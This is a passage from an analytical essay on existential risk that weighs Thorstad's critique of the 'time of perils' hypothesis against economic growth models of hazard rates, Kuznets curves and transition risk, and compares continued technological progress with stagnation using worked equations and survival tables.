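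Most of the existential risk in Ord's estimate comes from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars, or that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen couldn't get it to a neighbouring planet. He accepts that a civilisation spread across many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star. But that protection is many millennia away, and the argument requires the dangerous period to be short. Some writers expect settlement to increase existential risk by leading to military conflict in space. Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space.

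The benefit of space settlement depends on whether disasters on different worlds are independent. If five self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance that all five would perish in the same century would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the number of settlements doubled every century, starting with Earth alone, humanity would have more than five within three centuries. But if one catastrophe in twenty could reach every settlement, the risk of losing them all could not fall below 1% a century, however many there were.

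Thorstad may be too pessimistic about pandemics. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would have to survive a journey of several months to a settlement without anyone noticing, and then spread among people who already lived behind airlocks. A determined attacker could try to infect travellers with something that stayed dormant, but the distance would still give defenders more time. Thorstad seems to be right about a hostile superintelligence. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, so even if settlement removed every other danger, well over half of the total risk he estimated would remain.

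Some defenders of the hypothesis put more weight on inventions that would protect people where they already live. Cheap sensors might detect a new pathogen anywhere in the world, and barriers and sterilisation might stop it spreading. New ways of producing food could carry neutral countries through a nuclear winter, and local manufacturing could let them rebuild after global supply chains collapse. These proposals are more specific than an appeal to wisdom, and each describes how technology itself could reduce a particular danger.

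The proposals do not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, where Thorstad's extrapolation is strongest. They also count only against halting all technology, not against banning particular dangerous research.

Thorstad also rejects an economic argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to end the danger. He leaves aside whether a superintelligence might end it because, he says, AI raises too many questions for a single article.

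### Does the risk belong to centuries or to transitions?

In Thorstad's model, each century of the dangerous period carries its own risk, so humanity is less likely to survive a longer period. Some of his critics think this misdescribes the danger. They regard much of it as transition risk, which comes from changes that humanity will make only once.

One of them gives the example of a boat whose crew will have to put up a sail at some unknown time. Doing so carries a 50% risk that someone falls in, and the rest of the voyage is practically safe. If there is a one-in-three chance that the crew puts up the sail in the next century, the risk for that century is about 17%, close to Ord's estimate for humanity. The risk over the whole voyage is still only about 50%, but someone who projected 17% onto every later century would conclude that disaster was certain.

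In this example the dangerous period has no definite length. The crew might put up the sail next century or in ten thousand years, and waiting adds nothing to the total risk. Thorstad's demand for a short period is therefore no longer compelling. The total risk depends on how dangerous it is to put up the sail and whether the water is calm afterwards.

A sceptic in the same exchange asked why this transition should be the last dangerous one, since societies have always been changing. Nuclear weapons fit the sailing analogy poorly because they carry a lasting state risk. Humanity might also find arrangements that keep the risk at 1% a century, and it could then expect to last about 10,000 years.

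The critic who proposed the example conceded that it gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. It shows only that a high risk this century is compatible with a long future. It also doesn't support the argument against stagnation, because a crew that never puts up the sail avoids the risk of putting it up.

### What if the danger is permanent?

Thorstad draws conclusions about how much people should invest in reducing existential risk, and he doesn't recommend stagnation. But if the hypothesis is false, the argument against stagnation loses its third premise, and the consequences depend on how the hazard actually changes over time.

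If the danger to humanity stays constant whatever the level of technology, the pace of progress doesn't change the chance of surviving to any given date. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 10.7% chance of lasting another thousand years, whether technology advances quickly or stops tomorrow. The pace still matters for prosperity and health.

If the hazard keeps rising with technology, humanity will eventually destroy itself on every path. Even a civilisation that halts its technology faces a constant hazard above zero, though it can expect to last much longer. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a century. If technology halts at the start, humanity can expect to survive for 10,000 years. If progress doubles the hazard each century, the expected time is about 580 years. If progress goes twice as fast, so that the hazard doubles every fifty years, it is about 340 years. These figures are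 only illustrative, but the ranking holds whenever the hazard rises steadily with technology and the speed of invention does no additional harm.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise a related case in the December 2024 version of their paper, in a short passage headed "Acceleration can lower life expectancy". In their model of a society that balances consumption against safety, the hazard under growth eventually settles at a constant level above zero, δ*, if additional consumption loses its value only slowly as people grow richer. Stagnation at a low enough level of technology can keep the hazard far below δ*, so the expected time until catastrophe can be as long as we like. An acceleration can quickly bring the hazard close to δ* and cut civilisation's life expectancy to about 1/δ*. For example, if the hazard were 0.01% a year under stagnation and δ* were 0.1%, growth would reduce life expectancy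 from 10,000 years to about 1,000.

The passage describes a significant exception to the view that progress is safer, and it comes from that view's leading defenders. The exception applies only to a halt at a low level of technology, so it doesn't show that halting today would be safe. A civilisation that stopped where the hazard was higher than δ* would shorten its life expectancy.

The risk may also fall, but not nearly as far as longtermists hope. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 1% per century after that. The later risk is too high for the future to be astronomically valuable, but humanity could still expect to last about 6,500 years. If technology stagnated instead and the risk stayed at 4% per century, humanity could expect only about 2,450 years. If it stayed at 1%, humanity could expect almost 10,000. Stagnation and continued progress give the same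 expected survival time when the risk under stagnation is roughly 1.5% per century. So a partial fall in risk can make stagnation the worse choice, but only if the stagnant world is fairly dangerous.

Thorstad's critique therefore takes away the general argument against stagnation without showing that stagnation is safe.

### Acting on a hypothesis that may be true

Nobody can be certain that the hypothesis is false, and some of Thorstad's critics argue that a real chance of humanity reaching lasting safety is enough to act on, even if that chance is well below half. Thorstad has accepted in discussion that even a one-in-a-million probability for a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give risk reduction astronomical value.

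The same reasoning applies to stagnation. Let c be the probability that the hypothesis is true. If humanity keeps advancing, it faces a 20% risk each century. That risk falls to 0.01% after five centuries if the hypothesis is true, and stays at 20% forever if it is false. If humanity halts for good, the risk stays constant at a level below 20%. The table gives the chance of survival when c is 10%.

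| Years from now | Moving on | Halt at 1% a century | Halt at 4% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 90.4% | 66.5% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 36.6% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.1% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

For the first few thousand years, both halts are much safer than moving on. The halt at 4% remains safer for about 8,400 years and the halt at 1% for about 34,000. If the risk after the time of perils kept falling towards zero, moving on would offer a small chance of surviving forever, which a permanent halt at any constant hazard can't offer.

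A lower credence in the hypothesis delays the crossing surprisingly little. Moving on overtakes the halt at 1% after about 57,000 years if c is 1%, and after about 150,000 years if c is one in a million. Over a long enough period, moving on gives the better chance of survival for any c above zero. But when c is one in a million, that chance is only about one in three million, and few people would exchange thousands of fairly safe years for it.

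Expected survival time gives a less extreme test because it accounts for how small the chance is. With c at 10%, moving on gives about 33,000 expected years, against almost 10,000 for halting at 1% risk. With c at 1%, moving on gives only about 3,700 years, so halting is better. The two are equal when c is about 3%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed later risk. If that risk fell to 0.001% instead of 0.01%, a credence of about 0.3% would be enough. Someone who can imagine a safe enough future can therefore justify moving on with almost any credence. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast gains dominate a decision, and Thorstad raises the same worry about very small chances of infinite value.

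His further reply to the argument from small probabilities is that doubts add up. A credence of one in 100,000 divides the expected value of reducing existential risk by 100,000. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or about the moral theory behind the calculation, may reduce it further. He also stresses that the credence has to be in the hypothesis that the risk will fall and stay low, since it might fall and later rise again. If it fell to 0.01% a century but returned to 20% for one century in every hundred, humanity could expect to last about 43,000 years instead of a million.

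The table assumes that halting removes most of the danger. If a halted century were as risky as a progressing one, continuing to progress would be at least as safe at every date for any value of c. The table also assumes that the halt is permanent, whereas a halt of a few centuries at 1% risk each would barely reduce the chance of reaching the safe period.

We are also uncertain whether a halted world's risk would be high or low, and as time passes, the futures in which it is low make up a growing share of those in which anyone is still alive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a halted world would face a risk of only 0.01% a century, and a 90% chance that it would face 1%. After a million years, the halted civilisation has a 3.7% chance of surviving, compared with 1.2% for the one that moved on. A small chance of lasting safety therefore supports moving on only if stagnation doesn't offer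 a similar chance.

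## Would growing wealth bring the danger down?

There is also an economic reason to think the danger is temporary, which doesn't depend on people growing wiser or leaving the Earth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should therefore give up more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate could fall even while technology keeps creating new dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but it doesn't persuade him.

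The idea of an existential risk Kuznets curve comes from environmental economics. Pollution often rises when a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. This pattern is called an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar curve for inequality. The existential risk version replaces pollution with the hazard rate. In the environmental case, Thorstad thinks growing wealth may be enough to prevent the 10 to 20°C of warming that could threaten human survival, but too slow to prevent a great deal of lesser damage.

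### Why richer people buy more safety

The argument needs a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often write the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year's consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where C = 1 is a standard of living so low that life is no better than death. The larger γ (gamma) is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1.5, the formula simplifies to 2(1 − 1/√C), which never reaches 2 however rich the person becomes.

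For someone with these preferences, an extra year of life is worth 2(√C − 1) times a year's consumption. The multiple is two at C = 4, four at C = 9 and eighteen at C = 100. It rises because richer people gain little from consuming more in any one year but can still gain from living more years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's world at about C = 9. They start from an estimate that a year of life in the United States was worth about five times a year's consumption in 2019, and lower it to allow for somewhat poorer countries.

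This holds even if people care only about their own lives. They will pay more to avoid a catastrophe as they grow richer, and if they pay enough, their descendants will be safe too.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard economic models predict a gradual shift in priorities from growth to safety, and that the data seem consistent with them. But Ord estimated spending on existential risk at only about $100 million a year in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low for their purposes, because it leaves out the consumption people give up because of regulation, and spending on measures that also guard against smaller disasters. They add that people three centuries ago hardly had the concept of a human-made existential catastrophe, so they presumably spent nothing on preventing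 one.

### Aschenbrenner's first model

The first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019 and revised in 2020, divides the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption goods, C, and the other produces safety goods, H, such as pollution controls, arms treaties and laboratory protection. Each sector has workers who make the goods and scientists who invent new technology for making them. The hazard rate is

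δ_t = δ̄ · C_t^ε · H_t^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β (beta) measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If both outputs double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With ε = 1 and β = 0.8, for example, it rises by about 15%.

Suppose society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard falls exponentially as the economy grows, and humanity has a chance of never destroying itself. If the two are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level, so a catastrophe comes eventually. If ε is larger than β, the hazard rises without limit.

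But a richer society would change how it divides people between safety and other work. When ε is only moderately larger than β and extra consumption loses its value quickly, the best allocation moves people into the safety sector fast enough to bring the hazard back down, producing a Kuznets curve. Catastrophe remains inevitable if ε is much larger than β and each new discovery becomes much harder to make, because safety research then can't keep pace with the dangers of growth. It is also inevitable if ε is larger than β and extra consumption keeps too much of its value, because people then never shift enough effort into safety.

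Nobody knows the true values of ε and β. Reviewers who examined the model in detail thought the gap between them could plausibly be moderate or large, and that the model should change people's opinions only a little. They also doubted that the exponents are constant. Safety technology might become much more effective, in which case someone who measured the exponents now would wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. Society could also switch to less dangerous products, which would in effect lower ε.

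The same reviewers were more confident in two of the model's lessons. The first is that greater wealth gives people reason to spend more on survival. The second is that a time of perils can follow from a few simple assumptions, without a long list of predictions about particular inventions. The second lesson partly answers Thorstad's complaint that a sharp rise and fall in risk would be very unusual.

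### Thorstad's objections

*High risk, low reward* disputes the 2020 version on three points. Thorstad begins with the hazard equation, in which consumption causes the danger. That is reasonable for climate change, since consumption produces emissions. However, the people who put existential risk at 20% a century mostly worry about artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from advances in technology. One could replace consumption with technology in the equation, but technology is an input to both sectors, while consumption is an output of only one. Thorstad sees no reason to expect the results Aschenbrenner proved for consumption to hold for technology.

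He also doubts that a society can always make itself safer by moving people into the safety sector. With present technology, no amount of extra labour could stop a large asteroid. People would first have to develop a way of deflecting it, and Ord, among others, thinks this research would be a mistake because it could increase the danger. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, and their activities would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

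Finally, Aschenbrenner's results describe a society that allocates its resources optimally, but real countries would each rather let others pay for safety. The model allows for impatience, but not for cognitive biases or short election cycles.

A critic of the model sharpened the last point by noting that a single planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, yet the arsenals exist. Countries build them because they fear each other, and they may go on doing so however rich they become. A defender of the model replied that neglect of future generations is a larger problem than neglect of other countries. That may be true of the real world, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the model already handles impatience and leaves out rivalry between countries.

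### The revised model

All of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers below come from the December 2024 version of their paper, which uses a simpler model. They revised the paper on 23 December 2025, and Gan cites a further version dated 5 January 2026. In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still present the Kuznets curve as one of two ways technology can indirectly lower risk, the other being to provide technological solutions sooner.

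The new model has no separate safety sector. Technology A sets the highest level of consumption that people could have, and they choose what fraction x of it to enjoy:

C_t = A_t · x_t, with x_t between 0 and 1,

δ_t = δ̄ · A_t^α · x_t^β.

At x = 1, people make full use of every technology they have. At x = 0.6, they give up 40% of their potential consumption, either by banning dangerous production methods or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. Unlike the same paper's model without policy, this model includes a reason for the hazard to fall.

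Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so that new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also assume that β is larger than α. To see why, we can replace x with C/A, which turns the hazard into

δ_t = δ̄ · A_t^(α−β) · C_t^β.

If β is larger than α, people can always become safer by keeping their present standard of living and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If β is not larger than α, they can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. A further assumption is that β is above 1, which means that each additional sacrifice of consumption adds less safety than the one before.

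A planner then chooses x at every date to maximise expected utility. She discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) and may care very little about what happens in a thousand years. Let v be the discounted value she places on the whole future of civilisation. Raising consumption by a small percentage has a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ) and a harm proportional to βδv, since it adds to the risk of losing everything. She cuts x until the benefit and the harm are equal.

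While the world is poor, consumption is so valuable and the future worth so little that the benefit is greater even at x = 1. The planner then accepts every new technology in full, and the hazard grows at α times the growth rate of technology. Eventually the world is rich enough for the harm to catch up. From then on x falls, and the hazard is

δ_t = C_t^(1−γ)/(β · v_t).

Whether humanity can survive in the long run depends on γ. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v has one too. As consumption grows, C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero, and so does the hazard. At γ = 1.5, once v is close to its ceiling, the hazard halves every time consumption quadruples. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.

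If γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit. The value of the future keeps growing, but so does the benefit of consuming more, so the planner accepts a constant hazard above zero. If γ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. In both cases a catastrophe eventually happens, even with perfect policy.

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, economists' estimates of γ mostly lie between 1 and 2, a range that favours survival. But these estimates come from choices people make at ordinary levels of consumption, and the model applies them to people thousands of times richer, for whom we have no evidence. If γ fell below 1 at very high consumption, the long-run result would no longer hold.

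### The simulation

To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, with technology growth and the discount rate both at 2% a year. Their simulation can start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which puts the present at year 75. They choose δ̄ so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and so that the hazard starts to fall around year 100. The date of the peak is therefore one of their assumptions.

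The hazard rises to about 0.18% a year over the next 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

We can calculate from the paper's equations and parameters that, on this path, people give up about 60% of their potential consumption for safety a century from now, and almost 90% two centuries from now. Their consumption still grows to about three times today's level after one century and six times after two. Without those sacrifices, the hazard a century from now would be 0.8% a year instead of 0.12%.

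Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate what would happen if technology jumped ahead ten years today. Humanity would skip the risk of the next ten years, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt in all technology would lower that chance by about 0.7 points, and a century-long halt would lower it from 65% to about 59%.

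Greater patience could have much of the same effect as growth. Once the planner has started to buy safety, the simulated hazard is proportional to A^(−0.2) · v^(−0.8). Doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard by only 13%, because the new technology also brings new dangers. Halving the discount rate roughly doubles v when the world is rich, which lowers the hazard by about 43%. In this model, then, persuading people to care more about the future would reduce the hazard more than making them richer, if we knew how to persuade them.

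### Does the revision answer Thorstad?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They do answer his objection about consumption. In the new model, technology raises the hazard directly, and they prove their results for that case, so they don't have to assume that results about consumption also apply to technology.

The new model only partly answers the objection about dangerous safety technology. In the model, a society that declined to develop asteroid deflection would be choosing a lower x, and a safety technology with harmful side effects would count towards α. Asteroids are also a natural risk, and natural risk is a tiny part of the total. But this reply assumes that β is larger than α, which means that people can always use new technology to become safer without becoming poorer. Thorstad doubts something very close to this assumption.

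The equation also implies that people can bring the hazard from any technology as close to zero as they like if they give up enough consumption. This seems right for a dangerous factory, which they can close. It is less clear for a publicly available method of making a pathogen. A ban reduces the number of users but doesn't remove the knowledge, and one user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even a very rich and cautious society would then face some remaining hazard, and any constant hazard makes a catastrophe inevitable over unlimited time.

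Thorstad's objection about policy remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner. Whether such a failure exists is an empirical question that the model can't settle.

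*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also accepts that growing wealth would lead people to reduce the risk, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevented them. In its calculations, however, the hazard rises with consumption, either in proportion to the logarithm of consumption or towards an upper limit, so the hazard cannot fall while consumption keeps growing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Whether greater wealth raises or lowers the risk depends on the competition and the surrounding institutions.

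The model does not support leaving technology unregulated, as its authors stress. Growth makes the world safer in it largely because a richer society regulates more strictly. Faster growth without restrictions means that A rises while x stays fixed at 1, which makes catastrophe certain in the model.

### Slow growth can also fail

Technology doesn't have to stop for humanity to be doomed in this model. It only has to grow too slowly. Suppose that technology eventually grows as t^k instead of exponentially, so that its percentage growth rate keeps declining. With optimal policy and γ above 1, the hazard then falls in proportion to

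t^(−k(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).

Cumulative risk is finite only if the hazard falls faster than 1/t, so long-run survival requires

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)).

(The paper prints α − β in the denominator, but this is a sign error that would make the threshold negative.) At the simulated values the threshold is 2.5/0.5 = 5. If technology grows as t⁴, people grow richer forever and the hazard falls towards zero, but not fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe. The threshold is sensitive to γ, falling to 3 when γ is 2 and rising to 21 when γ is 1.1.

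This kind of growth is quite possible. In Aschenbrenner's first version, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to S^λ · A^φ, where S is the number of scientists, A is the stock of ideas, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If the number of scientists stops growing, A grows as t^(1/(1−φ)). If potential consumption is proportional to A, then k is above 5 only when φ is above 0.8, which would mean progress gets harder very slowly. MacAskill fears that discoveries are getting harder to make while the supply of researchers shrinks. If he is right, the world could fall below the threshold without anyone choosing to halt technology, although AI systems that did research might keep it above.

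Even an inevitable catastrophe may be a long way off. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls in proportion to (1 + t/100)^(−0.8), with t in years. Catastrophe is then certain over unlimited time, but humanity has a 47% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 7% chance of lasting a million. With a permanent halt that kept the hazard at 0.1% a year, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting even 10,000 years.

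Steady exponential growth at any positive rate leaves some chance of long-run survival, but slower growth lowers that chance. If technology grew at 1% a year from now on instead of 2%, humanity would spend twice as long at each level of technology. The planner would also value the future less, and so would buy no more safety at any level than under 2% growth. Cumulative risk would at least double, and the 65% chance of survival would fall to 43% or lower.

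### Growth against a permanent halt

The simulation allows a comparison between growth and a halt that begins today. The figures below are calculated from the paper's parameters, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not report them.

For the first 25 years on the growth path, x stays at 1 and the hazard is 0.1076% · e^(0.02s), where s is the number of years from now. After that the hazard is 1/(2v√C), where v is the value of the future. v changes at the rate (ρ + δ)v − u(C) per year and must approach its ceiling of 100 in the long run, which determines its whole path. Adding up the hazard numerically gives a cumulative risk of about 0.43 and a 65% long-run chance of survival, in agreement with the paper.

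The halted world faces 0.1% a year forever. The last column shows growth in a world that never adopts any safety policy.

| Years from now | Hazard per year under growth with optimal policy | Survival: growth with optimal policy | Survival: permanent halt | Survival: growth without policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16% | 92.6% | 95.1% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 70.9% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 5.6% |
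| 300 | 0.05% | 73.5% | 74.1% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 0.02% | 68.7% | 60.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 65.7% | 36.8% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 65.2% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

Even with optimal policy, the growing world is less likely than the halted one to have survived at any date in roughly the next 315 years. Its hazard rises at first and takes about 145 years to fall back to 0.1%, and it then needs about another 170 years to make up for the extra risk. (If we freeze the halted world's hazard at its exact simulated value of 0.1076%, the growing world catches up after about 270 years.) The growing world's chance of survival is never more than about four percentage points below the halted world's, and in the long run it is far higher.

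Growth would become the safer choice only after everyone alive today has died. The planner in the model still prefers growth, but in the short run she does so because it raises consumption.

The halted world stays dangerous partly because its people are impatient. At today's level of wealth and a discount rate of 2%, the planner never finds safety worth buying, so the hazard never falls. She would start buying it at a discount rate below about 0.75%. At 0.1%, she would give up about half of all consumption and cut the hazard to about 0.028% a year, giving the halted world a 6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A halted society that cared a great deal about its future could therefore last much longer than the table suggests, though it would still face some hazard every year.

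The comparison also assumes that all of today's risk would continue after a halt. If the risk were then 4% a century, the halted world would be safer for about 1,000 years, and if it were 1%, for about 4,300 years.

Growth without any safety policy is by far the most dangerous course in the table, giving humanity only a 5.6% chance of surviving two centuries. If the world instead waited 125 years to adopt safety measures, a century longer than the planner would, and then followed the optimal policy, its long-run chance of survival would be about 43% rather than 65%. Growth with this delay would still become safer than a halt, but only after about 840 years.

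## What if the danger comes from inventing new things?

In most of the models so far, the danger comes from having a technology, so moving on from it quickly can lower a civilisation's total risk. But perhaps humanity could live fairly safely with what it has already invented, and each new invention carries a risk. The danger would then be transition risk, and a civilisation that stopped inventing would face no more of it.

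### Urns and revolvers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have done more good than harm, but the urn may contain one that would destroy the civilisation that draws it. Nobody can tell what a ball is before drawing it, or put it back afterwards.

If each new invention has a chance q of being fatal, humanity survives n inventions with probability (1 − q)^n. At q = 0.1%, it has a 61% chance of surviving 500 inventions, whether it makes them in fifty years or five thousand.

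Humanity's survival so far is a little reassuring. If humanity has made a thousand important inventions, and each had carried a 0.3% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving this long would have been only 5%. But we could only ever look back on a record of survival, however high the risk had been, and later inventions may be far more powerful than earlier ones, so the record is weak evidence about how dangerous the next invention will be.

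The economist Chad Jones had already built a growth model on a similar idea in *Life and Growth* (2016), in which developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write its hazard rate as

δ_t = δ̄ · (Ȧ_t/A_t) · x_t^β.

Here Ȧ/A is the growth rate of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people allow themselves. If x stays at 1, doubling the growth rate doubles the hazard in each year but halves the number of years needed to reach any given level of technology, so the total hazard along the way doesn't change.

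Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Ten doublings, which multiply technology about a thousandfold, take about 350 years at 2% growth and about 175 years at 4%. Humanity's chance of surviving them is about 90% at any speed.

The speed of growth still affects how long humanity lasts. After a thousand years, a civilisation growing at 2% has a 75% chance of having survived, while one growing at 4% has a 56% chance because it has gone through twice as many doublings. If neither ever stops growing, both will eventually be destroyed. A civilisation that stops for good after ten doublings has a 90% chance of surviving forever, provided its existing technology poses no risk.

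### When would a planner stop?

In this model, someone who cared only about survival would stop advancing technology immediately. Jones's planner also values consumption, so she accepts some risk before stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that if γ is above 1, she raises technology only to a finite level.

We can see why if we assume she can reduce the risk only by stopping. Increasing technology by another 1% raises consumption by 1% in every later year, but it also carries a δ̄ × 1% chance of losing all those years. The increase is worth the risk until a year of life is worth 1/δ̄ times a year's consumption.

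Take δ̄ = 0.1, which means a risk of about 6.7% per doubling. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, compared with about four times today. At γ = 1.5 she gets there once consumption has quadrupled, having run a total risk of 13%. At γ = 1 the value of life rises more slowly as people grow richer. Starting from the same value today, she stops only after consumption has grown about 400-fold, at a total risk of 45%. If δ̄ is 0.25, or about 16% per doubling, she stops today for either value of γ. (These figures are illustrations and do not come from Jones.)

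Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) similarly weighs the growth that artificial intelligence might bring against its existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the risk in that model essentially equivalent to the roulette. They object that Jones assumes the tradeoff between growth and survival. They also find that the planner's decision to stop depends on exact parameter values, and that stopping is seldom the best policy in their more general model of transition risk.

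### Are two gambles worse at once?

In the roulette model, two inventions carry the same total risk whether people develop them together or one after the other. Developing them together might actually be safer, because a society on high alert might manage ten dangerous experiments almost as safely as one. It might also be more dangerous, because people would have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, and the experiments may interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

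Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for both possibilities by letting the hazard depend on the speed of development, Ȧ, raised to a power ζ (zeta):

δ_t = δ̄ · A_t^α · Ȧ_t^ζ · x_t^β.

The exponent α now determines whether later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones. As before, crossing a small step of technology dA takes a time of dA/Ȧ. With x fixed at 1, the total is

cumulative risk = ∫ δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

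Faster development lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is exactly 1, and raises the risk if ζ is above 1. The table shows what happens when a civilisation crosses the same range of technology twice as fast.

| ζ | Hazard per year is multiplied by | Total risk is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | 2 | 1 |
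| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

An acceleration therefore adds to the total risk only if it raises the yearly hazard by a larger factor than the speed.

### Why stopping can be safe when slowing down is not

If ζ is above zero and there is no state risk, stopping development completely is the safest path because it removes the risk. This holds even when ζ is below 1, which seems odd because slow development is then more dangerous than fast development.

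Suppose a civilisation's technology must grow about 7.4-fold to cross a certain range, which takes 100 years at 2% growth. At that growth rate, the civilisation faces a hazard of 0.1% a year. In this example ζ is 0.5, so the yearly hazard is proportional to the square root of the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Hazard per year | Years to cross | Cumulative risk in the first century | Cumulative risk of the whole crossing |
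|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.071% | 200 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | never crosses | 0 | 0 |

Over the first century, slower growth is always safer, and the risk falls smoothly to zero as growth does. Slower growth still raises the total risk over the whole crossing, because the slow civilisation has to develop everything the fast one does and faces some danger in each of the many extra years. A halted civilisation never develops those things, so halting removes all the higher levels of technology from the integral above, while slowing down changes the risk at each level.

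Campaigns to slow technology and campaigns to stop it therefore need different arguments. If people will eventually develop every possible technology, a slower pace helps only if ζ is above 1 or if they use the extra time to prepare. A halt avoids the later gambles whatever ζ is, but only if it is permanent. If it lasts a century and nobody learns anything in that time, it only delays the same gambles by a century.

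### If people respond to the danger

Faster development can also make people more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add their planner to the model, and she gives up more consumption when a burst of invention makes each year more dangerous. Once she has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the values in the paper's simulation, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. If ζ were 2, doubling the speed would double the total risk under a fixed policy, but would reduce it by about a third under the best policy (assuming α = −1).

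This result does not apply to a society that has not yet begun to restrict its consumption for safety. In the simulation, society starts doing so only 25 years from now. Until then, the threshold is still 1, and a faster pace adds to total risk if ζ is above 1.

The model also makes it cheap to guard against several dangers at once, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. If one safety measure protects against every experiment under way, people pay for it once when they run two experiments at the same time and twice when they run them one after the other. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. They think that in other plausible models, acceleration would probably no longer tend to lower risk.

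### Both kinds of risk together

Technology surely carries both kinds of risk. The equation with ζ can't represent this well, because it multiplies the whole hazard by the speed of development, so the hazard falls to zero when development stops. We need a hazard with one part that remains when development stops and another that grows with its speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider such a mixture in their revision of 23 December 2025. In a passage that 2PM quotes, the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that each additional experiment in a given year adds more danger than the last. Faster growth then raises transition risk but lowers state risk. According to the passage, the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract, they more cautiously call this rate "typically positive".

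A simple example shows why the stronger claim is plausible and what it assumes. Let g be the growth rate of technology, and let the hazard be

δ = s + k·g²,

where s is the state risk per year and k measures the danger of developing things quickly. A civilisation has to cross a distance D, measured as the natural logarithm of the factor by which technology must grow. This takes D/g years, so the total risk is

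D(s/g + k·g).

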